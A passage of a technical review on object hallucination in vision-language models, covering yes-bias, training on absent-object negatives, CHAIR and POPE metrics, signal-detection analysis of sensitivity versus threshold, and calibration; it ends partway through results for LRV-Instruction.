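# Training vision-language models on absent and contradicted objects: effects on hallucination, confidence and object recall

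## Object hallucination, the habit of answering yes, and training on absent objects

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a kitchen, it may correctly list the stove, the sink and the kettle, then add a refrigerator that is not there. Researchers call stating or implying that an absent object is in the image object hallucination. The error matters most to people who cannot check the picture themselves. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues noted in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) that many visually impaired users of automatic captions would rather have a correct description than a complete one.

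One remedy is to train the model further on negative instances, which are examples built around an absent object, a wrong attribute or relation, or a false premise. The training either uses the correct rejection as the target or marks the false answer as wrong. It is hard to tell what the model has learned from these examples. If it stops reporting refrigerators that aren't there, it may have become better at telling whether a kitchen contains one, or it may just answer "no" more readily to every question, even when a refrigerator is clearly visible.

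### How the model produces an answer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced LLaVA, an open model with a simple design whose successors appear in many hallucination experiments. Its image encoder is a network called CLIP, which turns the picture $X_v$ into a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. A connector, in LLaVA a single matrix $W$, converts these into $H_v = W Z_v$, vectors of the same size as the ones that stand for words. A language model (Vicuna, in this case) then processes the converted image together with the question. Its output layer assigns a probability to every token, meaning every word or piece of a word, that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $X_a$ of $L$ tokens, given the image and the question $X_q$, is the product of these steps:

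$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

A model's answer to "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" depends almost entirely on the first token. If the output layer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, the model usually answers "Yes". That 0.7 can come from the wording of the question, or from kitchens and refrigerators often appearing together in text, rather than from the image. Rohrbach and colleagues called the second influence a language prior.

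LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages. In the first, they adjusted only $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, called instruction tuning, they adjusted both $W$ and the language model, using 158,000 instructions with answers. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning, so every step raises the probability of the supplied answer. If those answers almost never reject anything, the model gets almost no training in rejecting.

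### Why ordinary training data may teach agreement

In *Visual Dialog*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016) observed that annotators who can see a picture seldom ask about objects that are not in it. For example, they ask whether there is a clock tower only when there is one. In VQA, a large question-answering dataset collected this way, answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a..." would score 87% on those questions. For their own dataset, Das and colleagues showed questioners a caption but not the picture, and "yes" made up 46.96% of yes-or-no answers, compared with 61.40% in VQA.

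Instruction data written by a language model can have the same bias. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write LLaVA's examples from captions and object coordinates, without the image. Their prompt allowed questions about things that were clearly absent, and one sample dialogue includes a question about whether other skiers are visible, answered "no". But most of the sample questions take something true for granted, such as "What color is the fire hydrant in the image?" Training on that question teaches the model the hydrant's colour, but also rewards it for treating whatever a question names as present. In *SVIT*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a larger dataset with GPT-4 in a similar way. Questions beginning with "what" were the largest category, at 38% in the conversations and 55% in the reasoning tasks, and many such questions can't naturally be answered "no".

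Answers that reject the premise of an open question, such as "none" or "nowhere", make up only about 0.4% of existing visual question-answering data, according to *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, 2024).

The suspected result is yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" more often than the truth warrants. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) measured it as the share of answers that were "yes" minus the share of questions whose true answer is "yes". LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on each of three tests where the true share is close to half. The bias varies a lot between models. On *PhD* (2024), a hallucination benchmark with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, open models ranged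 from 51.0% "yes" for Qwen-VL to 81.1% for LLaVA-1.1, with a mean of 69.1%. GPT-4o answered "yes" 46.1% of the time, slightly favoring "no". Some newer open models also show the bias. *VaPR* (2025) reports a clear preference for "yes" in fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL.

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), in which LLaVA's developers introduced LLaVA-1.5, attributes the original model's preference for "yes" to a lack of yes-or-no questions in its training set. There may also be other causes. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a high yes-rate even when the model receives no image, which suggests that the language model contributes to the bias. Chan and colleagues studied attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. In the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's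 32 layers, they took all the attention that went to the fixed opening text before the image and redistributed it between the image and the question. The yes-rate fell on all six of their tests, with no retraining.

That result shows that the yes-rate can be lowered without further training on negative instances. Unbalanced training data could still be the underlying cause, since it could have produced the attention pattern.

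### Negative instances, in one kitchen

The table shows three negative instances based on a photograph of a kitchen with a stove, a sink and a silver kettle, but no refrigerator. It also shows a fourth, which needs an edited picture.

| Kind | Training input | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Absent object | "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" | "No." |
| Wrong attribute | "Is the kettle red?" | "No, the kettle is silver." |
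| False premise | "What colour is the refrigerator?" | "There is no refrigerator in the image." |
| Edited image | Another kitchen, after an editor has removed its refrigerator, with "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" | "No." (For the original photograph: "Yes.") |

An absent object is harder to reject when it fits the scene. If a photo shows a kitchen without a refrigerator, a model can reject a giraffe just by recognizing that the scene is a kitchen. A refrigerator is a hard negative because it is plausible in a kitchen, so the scene suggests the wrong answer.

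Questions that presuppose an absent object pose a different problem. "What colour is the refrigerator?" cannot be answered with "no", and the likeliest continuation is a colour, even when the image contains no refrigerator. Lovenia and colleagues tested ten models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on questions whose correct answer was "none", "nowhere" or similar, and all ten scored below 10%.

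Edited images give the tightest control over wording. The question is the same for the original photograph and the edited one, so the text alone can't predict the answer. BEAF, one of the tests Chan and colleagues used, works this way and has 26,000 prompts. But editing can leave traces, and a model trained on edited pictures might learn to detect those traces instead of the missing object.

The same material can also be used in other formats. A trainer can write a false caption about the refrigerator ("a kitchen with a white refrigerator"), or a pair of answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presented an early large dataset of negative instances,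 which included absent objects, wrong attributes and altered facts.

### CHAIR: counting invented objects in descriptions

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR in 2018 to measure hallucination in captions. It covers the 80 object categories of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions and object labels. A program picks out the object words in a generated caption and uses a list of synonyms to map them to categories, so that "player" counts as "person". It then compares them with the objects that the annotators labelled or mentioned. There are two scores:

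$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In one of their examples, a model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image contained no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so the caption's $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33 and its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1.

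Object hallucination rates did not fall steadily between 2018 and 2023. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found invented objects in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, depending on the model. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, repeated the measurement on the same COCO test images with newer models, some of them pre-trained on as many as 129 million image-text pairs. The rates ranged from 8.1% to 13.5%, so the best of these models did no better than the best model of 2018. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA, an assistant built on a large language model, for short captions and found an invented object in 32.7% of them.

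Part of that jump comes from caption length. LLaVA's "short" captions averaged 64 words, and every extra object mentioned is another chance to be wrong. When Li and colleagues asked for "a brief description" instead, the figure rose to 62.7%. InstructBLIP, another 2023 model, scored 3.7% with captions of eight or nine words. CHAIR scores are therefore comparable only when the prompt and the length limit match. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for instance, prompts models for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens.

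A model can also lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects. To catch this, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports object recall alongside CHAIR. Object recall here is the share of objects in the image that the model's description mentions.

### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on parsing captions, so they turned the problem into yes-or-no questions. Their test, POPE, asks "Is there a ... in the image?" about equal numbers of present and absent objects. The original version has 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about present objects and three about absent ones. It comes in three settings, which differ in how they select the absent objects:

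- **Random** draws them by chance from the objects not in the image. For the kitchen, that might be a giraffe.
- **Popular** takes the three most frequent objects in the whole dataset that this image lacks, perhaps a car.
- **Adversarial** takes the three missing objects that most often appear alongside the ones present. This is where the refrigerator would turn up.

The design is based on Li and colleagues' finding that about half of the hallucinated objects in the captions they examined were among the ten most common in COCO.

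InstructBLIP's accuracy fell as the negatives got harder, from 88.7% on random questions to 81.4% on popular and 74.4% on adversarial ones. Its object recall, here the share of present objects that it confirmed, stayed at 93–94%, so the whole loss came from absent objects. Since half the questions are about present objects and half about absent ones, these figures imply that the share of absent objects it correctly rejected dropped from about 84% to 69% to 55%.

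Li and colleagues argued that POPE is also more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) had a standard deviation of only 0.78 points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% to 99% of the questions. A program that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 on any balanced test, whatever the wording, and LLaVA's four scores lay between 66.7 and 68.7.

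The check against captions is more persuasive. When asked directly about 1,034 objects that it mentioned in its captions, MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" for 961.

POPE is still widely used. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 27,000 questions about images from three collections, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) also uses POPE. The test's answer key comes from human labels, which contain errors.

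### One set of results, worked through

*CAST* (2026) gives the full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's popular setting:

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,360 | 140 |
| Object absent | 274 | 1,226 |

The standard measures follow directly:

- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right: (1,360 + 1,226) / 3,000 = 86.2%.
- Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right: 1,360 / 1,634 = 83.2%.
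- Object recall, or the true positive rate: 1,360 / 1,500 = 90.7%.
- True negative rate, the share of absent objects correctly rejected: 1,226 / 1,500 = 81.7%.
- Yes-rate: 1,634 / 3,000 = 54.5%, which is 4.5 points above the true share.

This same model answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three of the tests Chan and colleagues used. Yes-bias evidently depends on the questions as well as the model, so a model with a modest yes-rate on POPE may still have a severe bias on other tests.

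*CAST* steers the model's attention rather than training it on negatives, but its effect on these counts illustrates a problem common to both methods. False "yes" answers fell from 274 to 120, while missed objects rose from 140 to 223. Accuracy rose to 88.6% and the true negative rate to 92.0%, but object recall fell to 85.1%. The accuracy figure alone does not show that the model now misses more objects. The raw counts also do not show how much of the change comes from the model getting better at separating present from absent objects (its sensitivity) and how much from it requiring more evidence before answering "yes" (its criterion).

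### Two meanings of "overconfident"

Li and colleagues called LLaVA and two other models "over confident" because the models answered "yes" to nearly everything. In most other work on machine learning, a model is overconfident if its probabilities are higher than its accuracy, for example if it assigns 95% to answers that are right only 80% of the time. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* measures confidence from the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" tokens, and calls a model overconfident because its "yes" answers get higher probabilities than its "no" answers. That difference alone does not show that the probabilities are too high, which would require comparing them with accuracy.

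Yes-bias and miscalibrated confidence can occur separately. For example, two models might each answer 100 questions about whether an object is present, where "yes" is the correct answer to 50. The first model answers "yes" 50 times and "no" 50 times, gets 35 of each right, and always gives its answer a probability of 99%. It has no yes-bias, but its confidence is 29 points higher than its accuracy. The second model answers "yes" 80 times with a probability of 60%, and 48 of those answers are right. It answers "no" 20 times with a probability of 90%, and 18 of those are right. Its probabilities match its accuracy, but it answers "yes" 30 times more often than it should.

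The match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and the usual measure of it is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

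Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them are right, so accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.70, and 24 are right, so accuracy is 0.60 and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

The ECE formula takes absolute values, so an ECE of 0.13 does not show whether a model is underconfident or overconfident. A low ECE also does not prove that a model is useful. A program that guessed at random on a balanced test, with 50% confidence each time, would have an ECE close to zero.

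## Theory: moving the threshold for yes versus telling present from absent

Signal detection theory can separate sensitivity (how well someone tells present from absent) from criterion (the threshold for saying yes) in results such as the *CAST* counts above. Psychologists first used it to study perception, but it applies wherever someone must decide from uncertain evidence whether something is there. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some reported a problem more readily than others.

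The theory predicts that changing the mix of training answers can raise a vision-language model's score on a test such as POPE without making the model better at telling present objects from absent ones.

### How the training answers set the threshold

Suppose a model cannot distinguish 100 training questions from one another, and the correct answer to 73 of them is "yes". If it gives "Yes" a probability of $p$ on all of them, the average loss in supervised fine-tuning is $-0.73\log p - 0.27\log(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = 0.73$. With enough training, the probability of "Yes" therefore approximates the chance that the object is present, given the image $v$ and the question $q$, among cases like those in the training data. (DPO has no such resting point. If "No" always beats "Yes" for some kind of question, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens. The derivation here is for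 supervised fine-tuning.)

Bayes' rule splits the log odds of that probability into two terms:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{present}\mid v,q)}{P(\text{absent}\mid v,q)} = \log\frac{p(v\mid \text{present},q)}{p(v\mid \text{absent},q)} + \log\frac{P(\text{present}\mid q)}{P(\text{absent}\mid q)}$$

The first term is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the image favours "yes" over "no". The second is the log prior odds, which the model learns from how often the answer to such questions was "yes" in training.

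A kitchen photograph might be twice as likely to come from a kitchen without a refrigerator as from one with a refrigerator. If 73% of the training answers were "yes", the prior odds of "yes" are 2.7 to 1. The image halves them to 1.35 to 1, so the model gives "yes" a probability of 57% and answers wrongly if there is no refrigerator. If the training answers were balanced, the same visual evidence would give "yes" a probability of only 33%, and the model would answer "no".

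A model that always picks the likelier answer says "yes" whenever the two terms add up to more than zero. Changing the share of "yes" answers in training changes the second term, which changes how much visual evidence the model needs to say "yes".

### Sensitivity and criterion

The standard model puts the evidence on a single scale. When the object is absent, the evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the object is present, the distribution has the same spread but a mean of $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"), and the distance between the two means is the sensitivity. The log likelihood ratio at a point $x$ on the scale is $d'x - d'^2/2$, which is zero halfway between the means.

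The criterion $c$ is the distance from that midpoint to the point where the model switches from "no" to "yes". Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives where it should lie for someone who wants as many right answers as possible. Measured from the midpoint, the result is:

$$c = -\frac{1}{d'}\log\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}$$

A negative $c$ means that weak evidence is enough for a "yes".

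One can also estimate both quantities from a model's answers, without knowing anything about its training. Let $H$ be the hit rate, which is the same as object recall on a yes-or-no test, and let $FA$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of absent objects that the model says are present. Then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(FA)}{2}$$

Here $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.841) = 1$. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes $z$ infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses these formulas to score yes-or-no answers about pairs of animal photographs. It avoids infinite values by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to the number of questions.

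### A worked example

Two hypothetical models have the same sensitivity, $d' = 2$. One was trained on data in which 73% of the answers were "yes", and the other on balanced data. The log of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so the first model's criterion is $-1/2 = -0.5$, while the second's is 0. The table shows how both would do on a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects.

| | 73% "yes" in training | 50% "yes" in training |
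|---|---|---|
| Criterion $c$ | −0.5 | 0 |
| Hit rate (object recall) | 93.3% | 84.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| Yes-rate | 62.1% | 50.0% |

Balanced training changes only the threshold for saying yes. This raises accuracy by three points and halves the false alarms, but lowers object recall by nine points. With 1,000 present and 1,000 absent objects, the model with balanced training wrongly reports 150 fewer absent objects and misses 92 more present ones.

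The first column is almost the same as InstructBLIP's results on POPE's popular setting, where recall is 93–94% and the false-alarm rate is about 31%. This does not show that 73% of InstructBLIP's training answers were "yes", since other causes could produce the same criterion.

The yes-rate is a cruder measure of bias than $c$. *HallusionBench* (2023) measures bias by the same difference in "yes" shares as Chan and colleagues. This difference is 12 points for the first model in the table. A model with the same criterion but a sensitivity of 3 would have a difference of only 7 points, because it would make fewer misses and fewer false alarms. A falling yes-rate can therefore come from better discrimination as well as from a stricter threshold.

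### The same shift in the model's confidence

The prior also affects the probabilities. If an image favours neither answer, the first model assigns "Yes" a probability of 73%, but on a balanced test the object is present in only half of such cases. Averaged over the whole test, the model's probability of presence is 61%, although the object is present in 50% of cases.

The model is overconfident when it answers "yes" and underconfident when it answers "no". At 73% confidence, its "yes" answers are right 50% of the time. Its "no" answers at the same confidence are right 88% of the time, because the prior has pulled its probabilities away from "no". An expected calibration error that pools both answers hides most of this. Pooled accuracy at 73% confidence is 68%, so the 23-point gap for "yes" and the 15-point gap for "no" partly cancel, leaving a gap of 5 points.

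Balanced training removes the problem only on balanced tests. On VQA's "Do you see a..." questions, the balanced model is underconfident that the object is present. When it assigns a probability of 50%, the object is there 87% of the time. It would score 84.1%, worse than answering "yes" every time. A model with the same sensitivity and the right criterion for those questions, −0.95, would score 91.5%.

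The opposite happens when absent objects are common, such as when a user goes through a long checklist of things that might be in a room. Suppose only 10% of the objects on the list are present. The balanced model still gets 84.1% of its answers right, but 63% of its "yes" answers are now wrong. A criterion of 1.1 gives the best accuracy here, 93.0%, but it cuts recall to 46%, so the most accurate threshold may be a poor choice for a user who needs to find things.

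Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, tested this kind of mismatch on a small neural network. They trained it on 500 artificial examples from each of two classes, then tested it on sets in which one class made up between 10% and 90% of cases. To correct the network's outputs without retraining, they multiplied each class's probability by the ratio of its test share to its training share, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. Using the true shares, this raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when that class made up 10% of cases, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it made up 90%. It made no difference at 50%. They also developed a method that estimates the new shares from unlabelled test cases, and it recovered most of the gain.

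The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In Landy's derivation, this harm and the prior odds shift the threshold by separate amounts that add together. If a false "yes" does three times as much harm as a missed object, the threshold should rise by $\log 3 / d'$, or 0.55 in the worked example. Moving the threshold can therefore be worthwhile for people who cannot check the picture, even if the model gets no better at telling present objects from absent ones.

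### Where real training departs from the simple model

The worked example uses one prior for all questions, but a language model's prior depends on the wording. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports a case in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to complete a caption about a girl smelling a mushroom. When the caption said that a woman was holding the mushroom "up to her", the prior probability of "nose" was 0.998. Changing those words to "in front of her" lowered it to 0.148, and the model's answer for the same image changed from "nose" to "face". Negative instances that all use one question template might therefore lower the prior for that template but leave it high for other wordings.

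A model's learned prior can also differ from the frequencies in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) makes this point about image classifiers and recommends estimating the prior from the model's own predictions. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, do something similar for models that generate text. They feed in images of random noise to estimate how likely a caption is without visual evidence, then divide the caption's probability for the real image by that figure, or by a power of it. In one of their examples, the prior slightly favours "people are cooking in a kitchen" over the correct "people are posing in a kitchen". The correction improved results on several tests with plausible wrong captions, and sometimes helped even on the model's own training data. The frequencies there had not changed, so the model must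 have learned a biased estimate of them.

Hard negatives depart further from the assumption behind the correction that Saerens and colleagues use. The correction assumes that only the proportions of the classes change, while the kinds of examples within each class stay the same. Adding kitchens without refrigerators, rather than kitchens without giraffes, changes the kinds of examples in the "absent" class as well as its size. Lin and colleagues make the corresponding assumption about images and captions, and call it strong.

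On POPE, InstructBLIP's recall stays steady across the three settings while its false alarms rise, which suggests that its threshold on the evidence scale did not move. By the formulas above, $d'$ falls from roughly 2.5 on random questions to 2.0 on popular and 1.6 on adversarial ones, and $c$ goes from −0.3 to −0.5 to −0.7. The criterion appears to loosen only because harder negatives shift the midpoint from which $c$ is measured. Values of $c$ are therefore comparable only between models evaluated on the same test.

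Hard negatives can also improve sensitivity. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) analyses a simplified setting in which two objects have normally distributed features and appear together in some share of the training images. The detector learned for one object also gives weight to the features of the other, in proportion to that share. A model trained mostly on kitchens with both a stove and a refrigerator could therefore come to treat the stove as evidence of a refrigerator. Training on images with a stove and no refrigerator would weaken that link, making the model better at telling whether a refrigerator is present.

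### Formal results on learning with and without negative examples

Some theorists have asked whether a learner that sees only true statements can avoid making false ones. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, represent the true statements as a set $K$ and a language model's possible outputs as a set $G$. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. A detector knows only that $K$ is one of a countable list of candidate sets. It receives the members of $K$ one by one, can check whether a given statement is in $G$, and guesses after each step whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its guesses are right from some point on.

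Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector given only true statements can't succeed unless a learner could also use those statements to identify which candidate is $K$. For most collections of candidates, no learner can do this.

A small case shows the difficulty. Number the possible statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose that either the first $n$ are true, for some unknown $n$, or all of them are, and that the model under test can output every statement. If the detector receives only statements 1 to $n$, over and over, it must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates, because those may be the only true ones. Once it does, the stream adds statement $n+1$ and repeats the enlarged set until the detector reaches the same conclusion again. If this continues forever, every statement appears. All of them are then true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector has wrongly said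 that it does infinitely many times. (Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, sets of multiples such as 2, 4, 6 and so on, and it is mistaken. A learner can identify such a set from the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. The theorem does not rely on that example.)

If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable list. It only has to check whether the model can output any of those statements, because if the model hallucinates, one of its false outputs will eventually appear among them.

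Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, had already proved a similar result for text generation. They required a model to output nothing false and to have breadth, meaning that it can produce every true statement it has not yet seen. When $K$ cannot be identified from true statements, no model that writes one token at a time can learn to do both from true examples alone. It can still learn to avoid falsehoods if it gives up breadth. With labelled false examples as well, a model can achieve both goals for every countable collection. Later work extended the impossibility result beyond token-by-token generators.

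The trade-off resembles the one between invented and missed objects, but these theorems apply only loosely to images. Kalavasis and colleagues say that most of their results extend to models that respond to prompts, and a prompt could include an image. But both papers assume correct labels, and their guarantees for learning with negatives require an unlimited supply of examples. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether noisy ones would be enough. Neither paper's guarantees cover training on 10,000 negative instances with imperfect object labels.

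The format of the training data also matters, because a negative example in these theorems is a false statement labeled as false. The rejected answer in a DPO pair fits this definition. A supervised example with the target "No." is technically a true statement, but it carries the same information because "yes" and "no" exclude each other. Ordinary caption data contains few negatives in this formal sense, since a correct caption of a kitchen can leave out the refrigerator without implying that there isn't one.

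Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect errors in generation to errors in classification. They imagine a mix of half valid statements and half randomly chosen errors, and use the language model to classify it, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, then:

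$$\text{generation error} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{classification error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their actual frequency in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because if it were large, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the loss. If a model with small $\delta$ misclassifies 10% of the mix, and erroneous statements far outnumber valid ones, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong.

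The bound covers pretrained models that learned from error-free data, and Kalai and colleagues allow for inputs other than text. But it is uninformative for yes-or-no questions. Each has one right and one wrong answer, so $|V|/|E|$ is 1, and the bound is positive only if the classifier is wrong more than half the time. Their separate theorem for multiple-choice questions does apply. With two options, it implies that the model's error rate is at least that of the best classifier obtainable from any model of the same type, so moving the threshold cannot reduce the error rate below that level.

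The bound also implies that a pretrained model can avoid errors in open-ended generation only by becoming miscalibrated, meaning that $\delta$ is large. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that later training often reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. Fewer false "yes" answers on POPE need not worsen calibration, because $\delta$ concerns the probabilities of whole statements at a single cutoff, and a yes-or-no model with good visual evidence can be both accurate and calibrated.

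### Telling a moved threshold from better discrimination

The simplest check is to calculate $d'$, which measures how well the model tells present from absent objects, before and after training. For the *CAST* counts, $d'$ rises from 2.23 to 2.45, with a standard error of about 0.06 for each value, while the threshold $c$ moves from −0.21 to +0.18. Under the standard assumptions, changing the threshold alone could have raised the original model's accuracy to at most 86.7%, whereas steering raised it to 88.6%. Most of the gain would then come from better discrimination, even though recall fell.

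That conclusion depends on the evidence having the same spread for present and absent objects. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect and point out that it cannot be tested with yes-or-no answers alone. If the standard deviation of the evidence were 1.8 times as large for present objects as for absent ones, a moved threshold alone could account for both sets of counts. A difference that large is plausible because present objects range from a refrigerator that fills the frame to a spoon in the corner.

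Comparing recall at a matched false-alarm rate avoids the assumption. The difference between the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gives each answer a score, so one can raise the original model's cutoff until its false-alarm rate equals the trained model's, then compare their recall. In the *CAST* example, the steered model confirms 85.1% of present objects at a false-alarm rate of 8%. If the spreads are equal, the original model would confirm only about 79% at that rate. If they differ by a factor of 1.8, it would also confirm 85%, and steering would have done no better than raising the cutoff.

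A low hallucination rate does not show that a model can tell present objects from absent ones, because answering "no" more often also lowers the rate. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an intervention on a model's internal activations that, at its strongest setting, cut hallucination to 6.0% on the validation data. Recall on the test data fell from 92% to 73%, which the paper attributes to over-correction toward "no".

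Reversing a question can show whether a model has merely learned a bias towards the word "No". After training on "Is there a refrigerator in the image?", the test question could be "Is the refrigerator missing from the image?" A model that now requires more evidence of presence should answer "yes" more often, while one biased towards the word "No" should answer "no" more often. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used reversed questions this way in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asking text-only language models whether a tool was suitable for a task. Four of the 16 models tested seemed to avoid approving the tool mainly because of a bias towards the answer "No". The other twelve still tended to avoid approving it after the researchers corrected for that bias.

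Higher accuracy on new questions is still weak evidence of higher sensitivity, because a shift in threshold can also transfer to new questions. Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold of several models by training each on answers from a copy of itself with altered activations. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but the shift carried over to six other benchmarks, two of which did not use yes-or-no answers. Accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant and fell where it had been too permissive. When they instead trained models on correct answers, which is closer to fine-tuning on negative instances, sensitivity rose and the threshold also moved.

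## Training experiments scored with yes-or-no questions

Papers that train models on negative instances seldom report $d'$, and many leave out recall. They usually give accuracy and F1 on POPE. Half of POPE's questions are about present objects, so those two numbers are enough to recover the rest. With $A$ for accuracy and $F$ for F1:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F\,(1-A)}{1-F} \qquad \text{true negative rate} = 2A - \text{recall}$$

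The *CAST* counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B give $A = 0.862$ and $F = 0.868$, and from these the formula gives the correct recall, 90.7%. Applied to the published training results, the formula shows that similar gains in accuracy can come with very different changes in recall.

### How GPT-4 wrote LRV-Instruction

The current form of the method began with LRV-Instruction, a 2023 dataset by Liu and colleagues (a different team from LLaVA's developers). It pairs 35,000 images with 400,000 instructions, 180,000 of them negative.

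GPT-4 wrote the instructions and answers without seeing any pictures. Most of its input came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have drawn boxes around regions and described each one, typically 21 per image. For a photograph of elephants, the prompt listed entries such as "a baby elephant" and "an orange bucket on the ground", each with the position and size of its box. GPT-4 had to write 20 instructions with answers, covering ten tasks drawn at random from a list of 16. The answers had to stay under 30 words because long synthetic answers in earlier datasets often described things not in the image.

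The negative instructions come in three levels. For the first, GPT-4 wrote six misleading instructions per image about absent objects, activities, attributes or interactions, such as "Can you spot a hot air balloon above the tall tree?" For the second, it gave real objects false attributes, such as clothes that a woman in the image isn't wearing. For the third, it changed facts in the captions of news photographs and charts, so that a chart of COVID-19 cases in Japan led to a question about influenza cases in France. On the first two levels, GPT-4 also explained why each instruction was misleading, and the explanation became the target answer. On the third, the target answer was "No" followed by the original fact.

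One of the published answers is "There is no hot air balloon mentioned in the image." The word "mentioned" suggests that GPT-4 was working from text. About 21 region captions can't cover everything in a photograph, so an object GPT-4 treated as absent may be visible. Ten expert annotators checked 500 random examples and found 91% of the instructions appropriate and 85% of the answers acceptable. If the sample is representative, about 60,000 of the answers are faulty. Liu and colleagues give no separate figure for the negatives.

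### Results with LRV-Instruction

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, MiniGPT4 and mPLUG-Owl, and compared each with its original version. In MiniGPT4, they trained only the layer that connects the image features to the language model. In mPLUG-Owl, they adjusted the language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged.

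The clearest results come from MME, a 2023 test with 14 subtasks. Each image has two yes-or-no questions, one with the answer "yes" and the other "no". The $d'$ values below are calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy when the answer is "yes" | Accuracy when the answer is "no" | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | 62% → 69% | 55% → 78% | 0.43 → 1.27 |
| MiniGPT4-7B | 53% → 58% | 54% → 68% | 0.18 → 0.67 |

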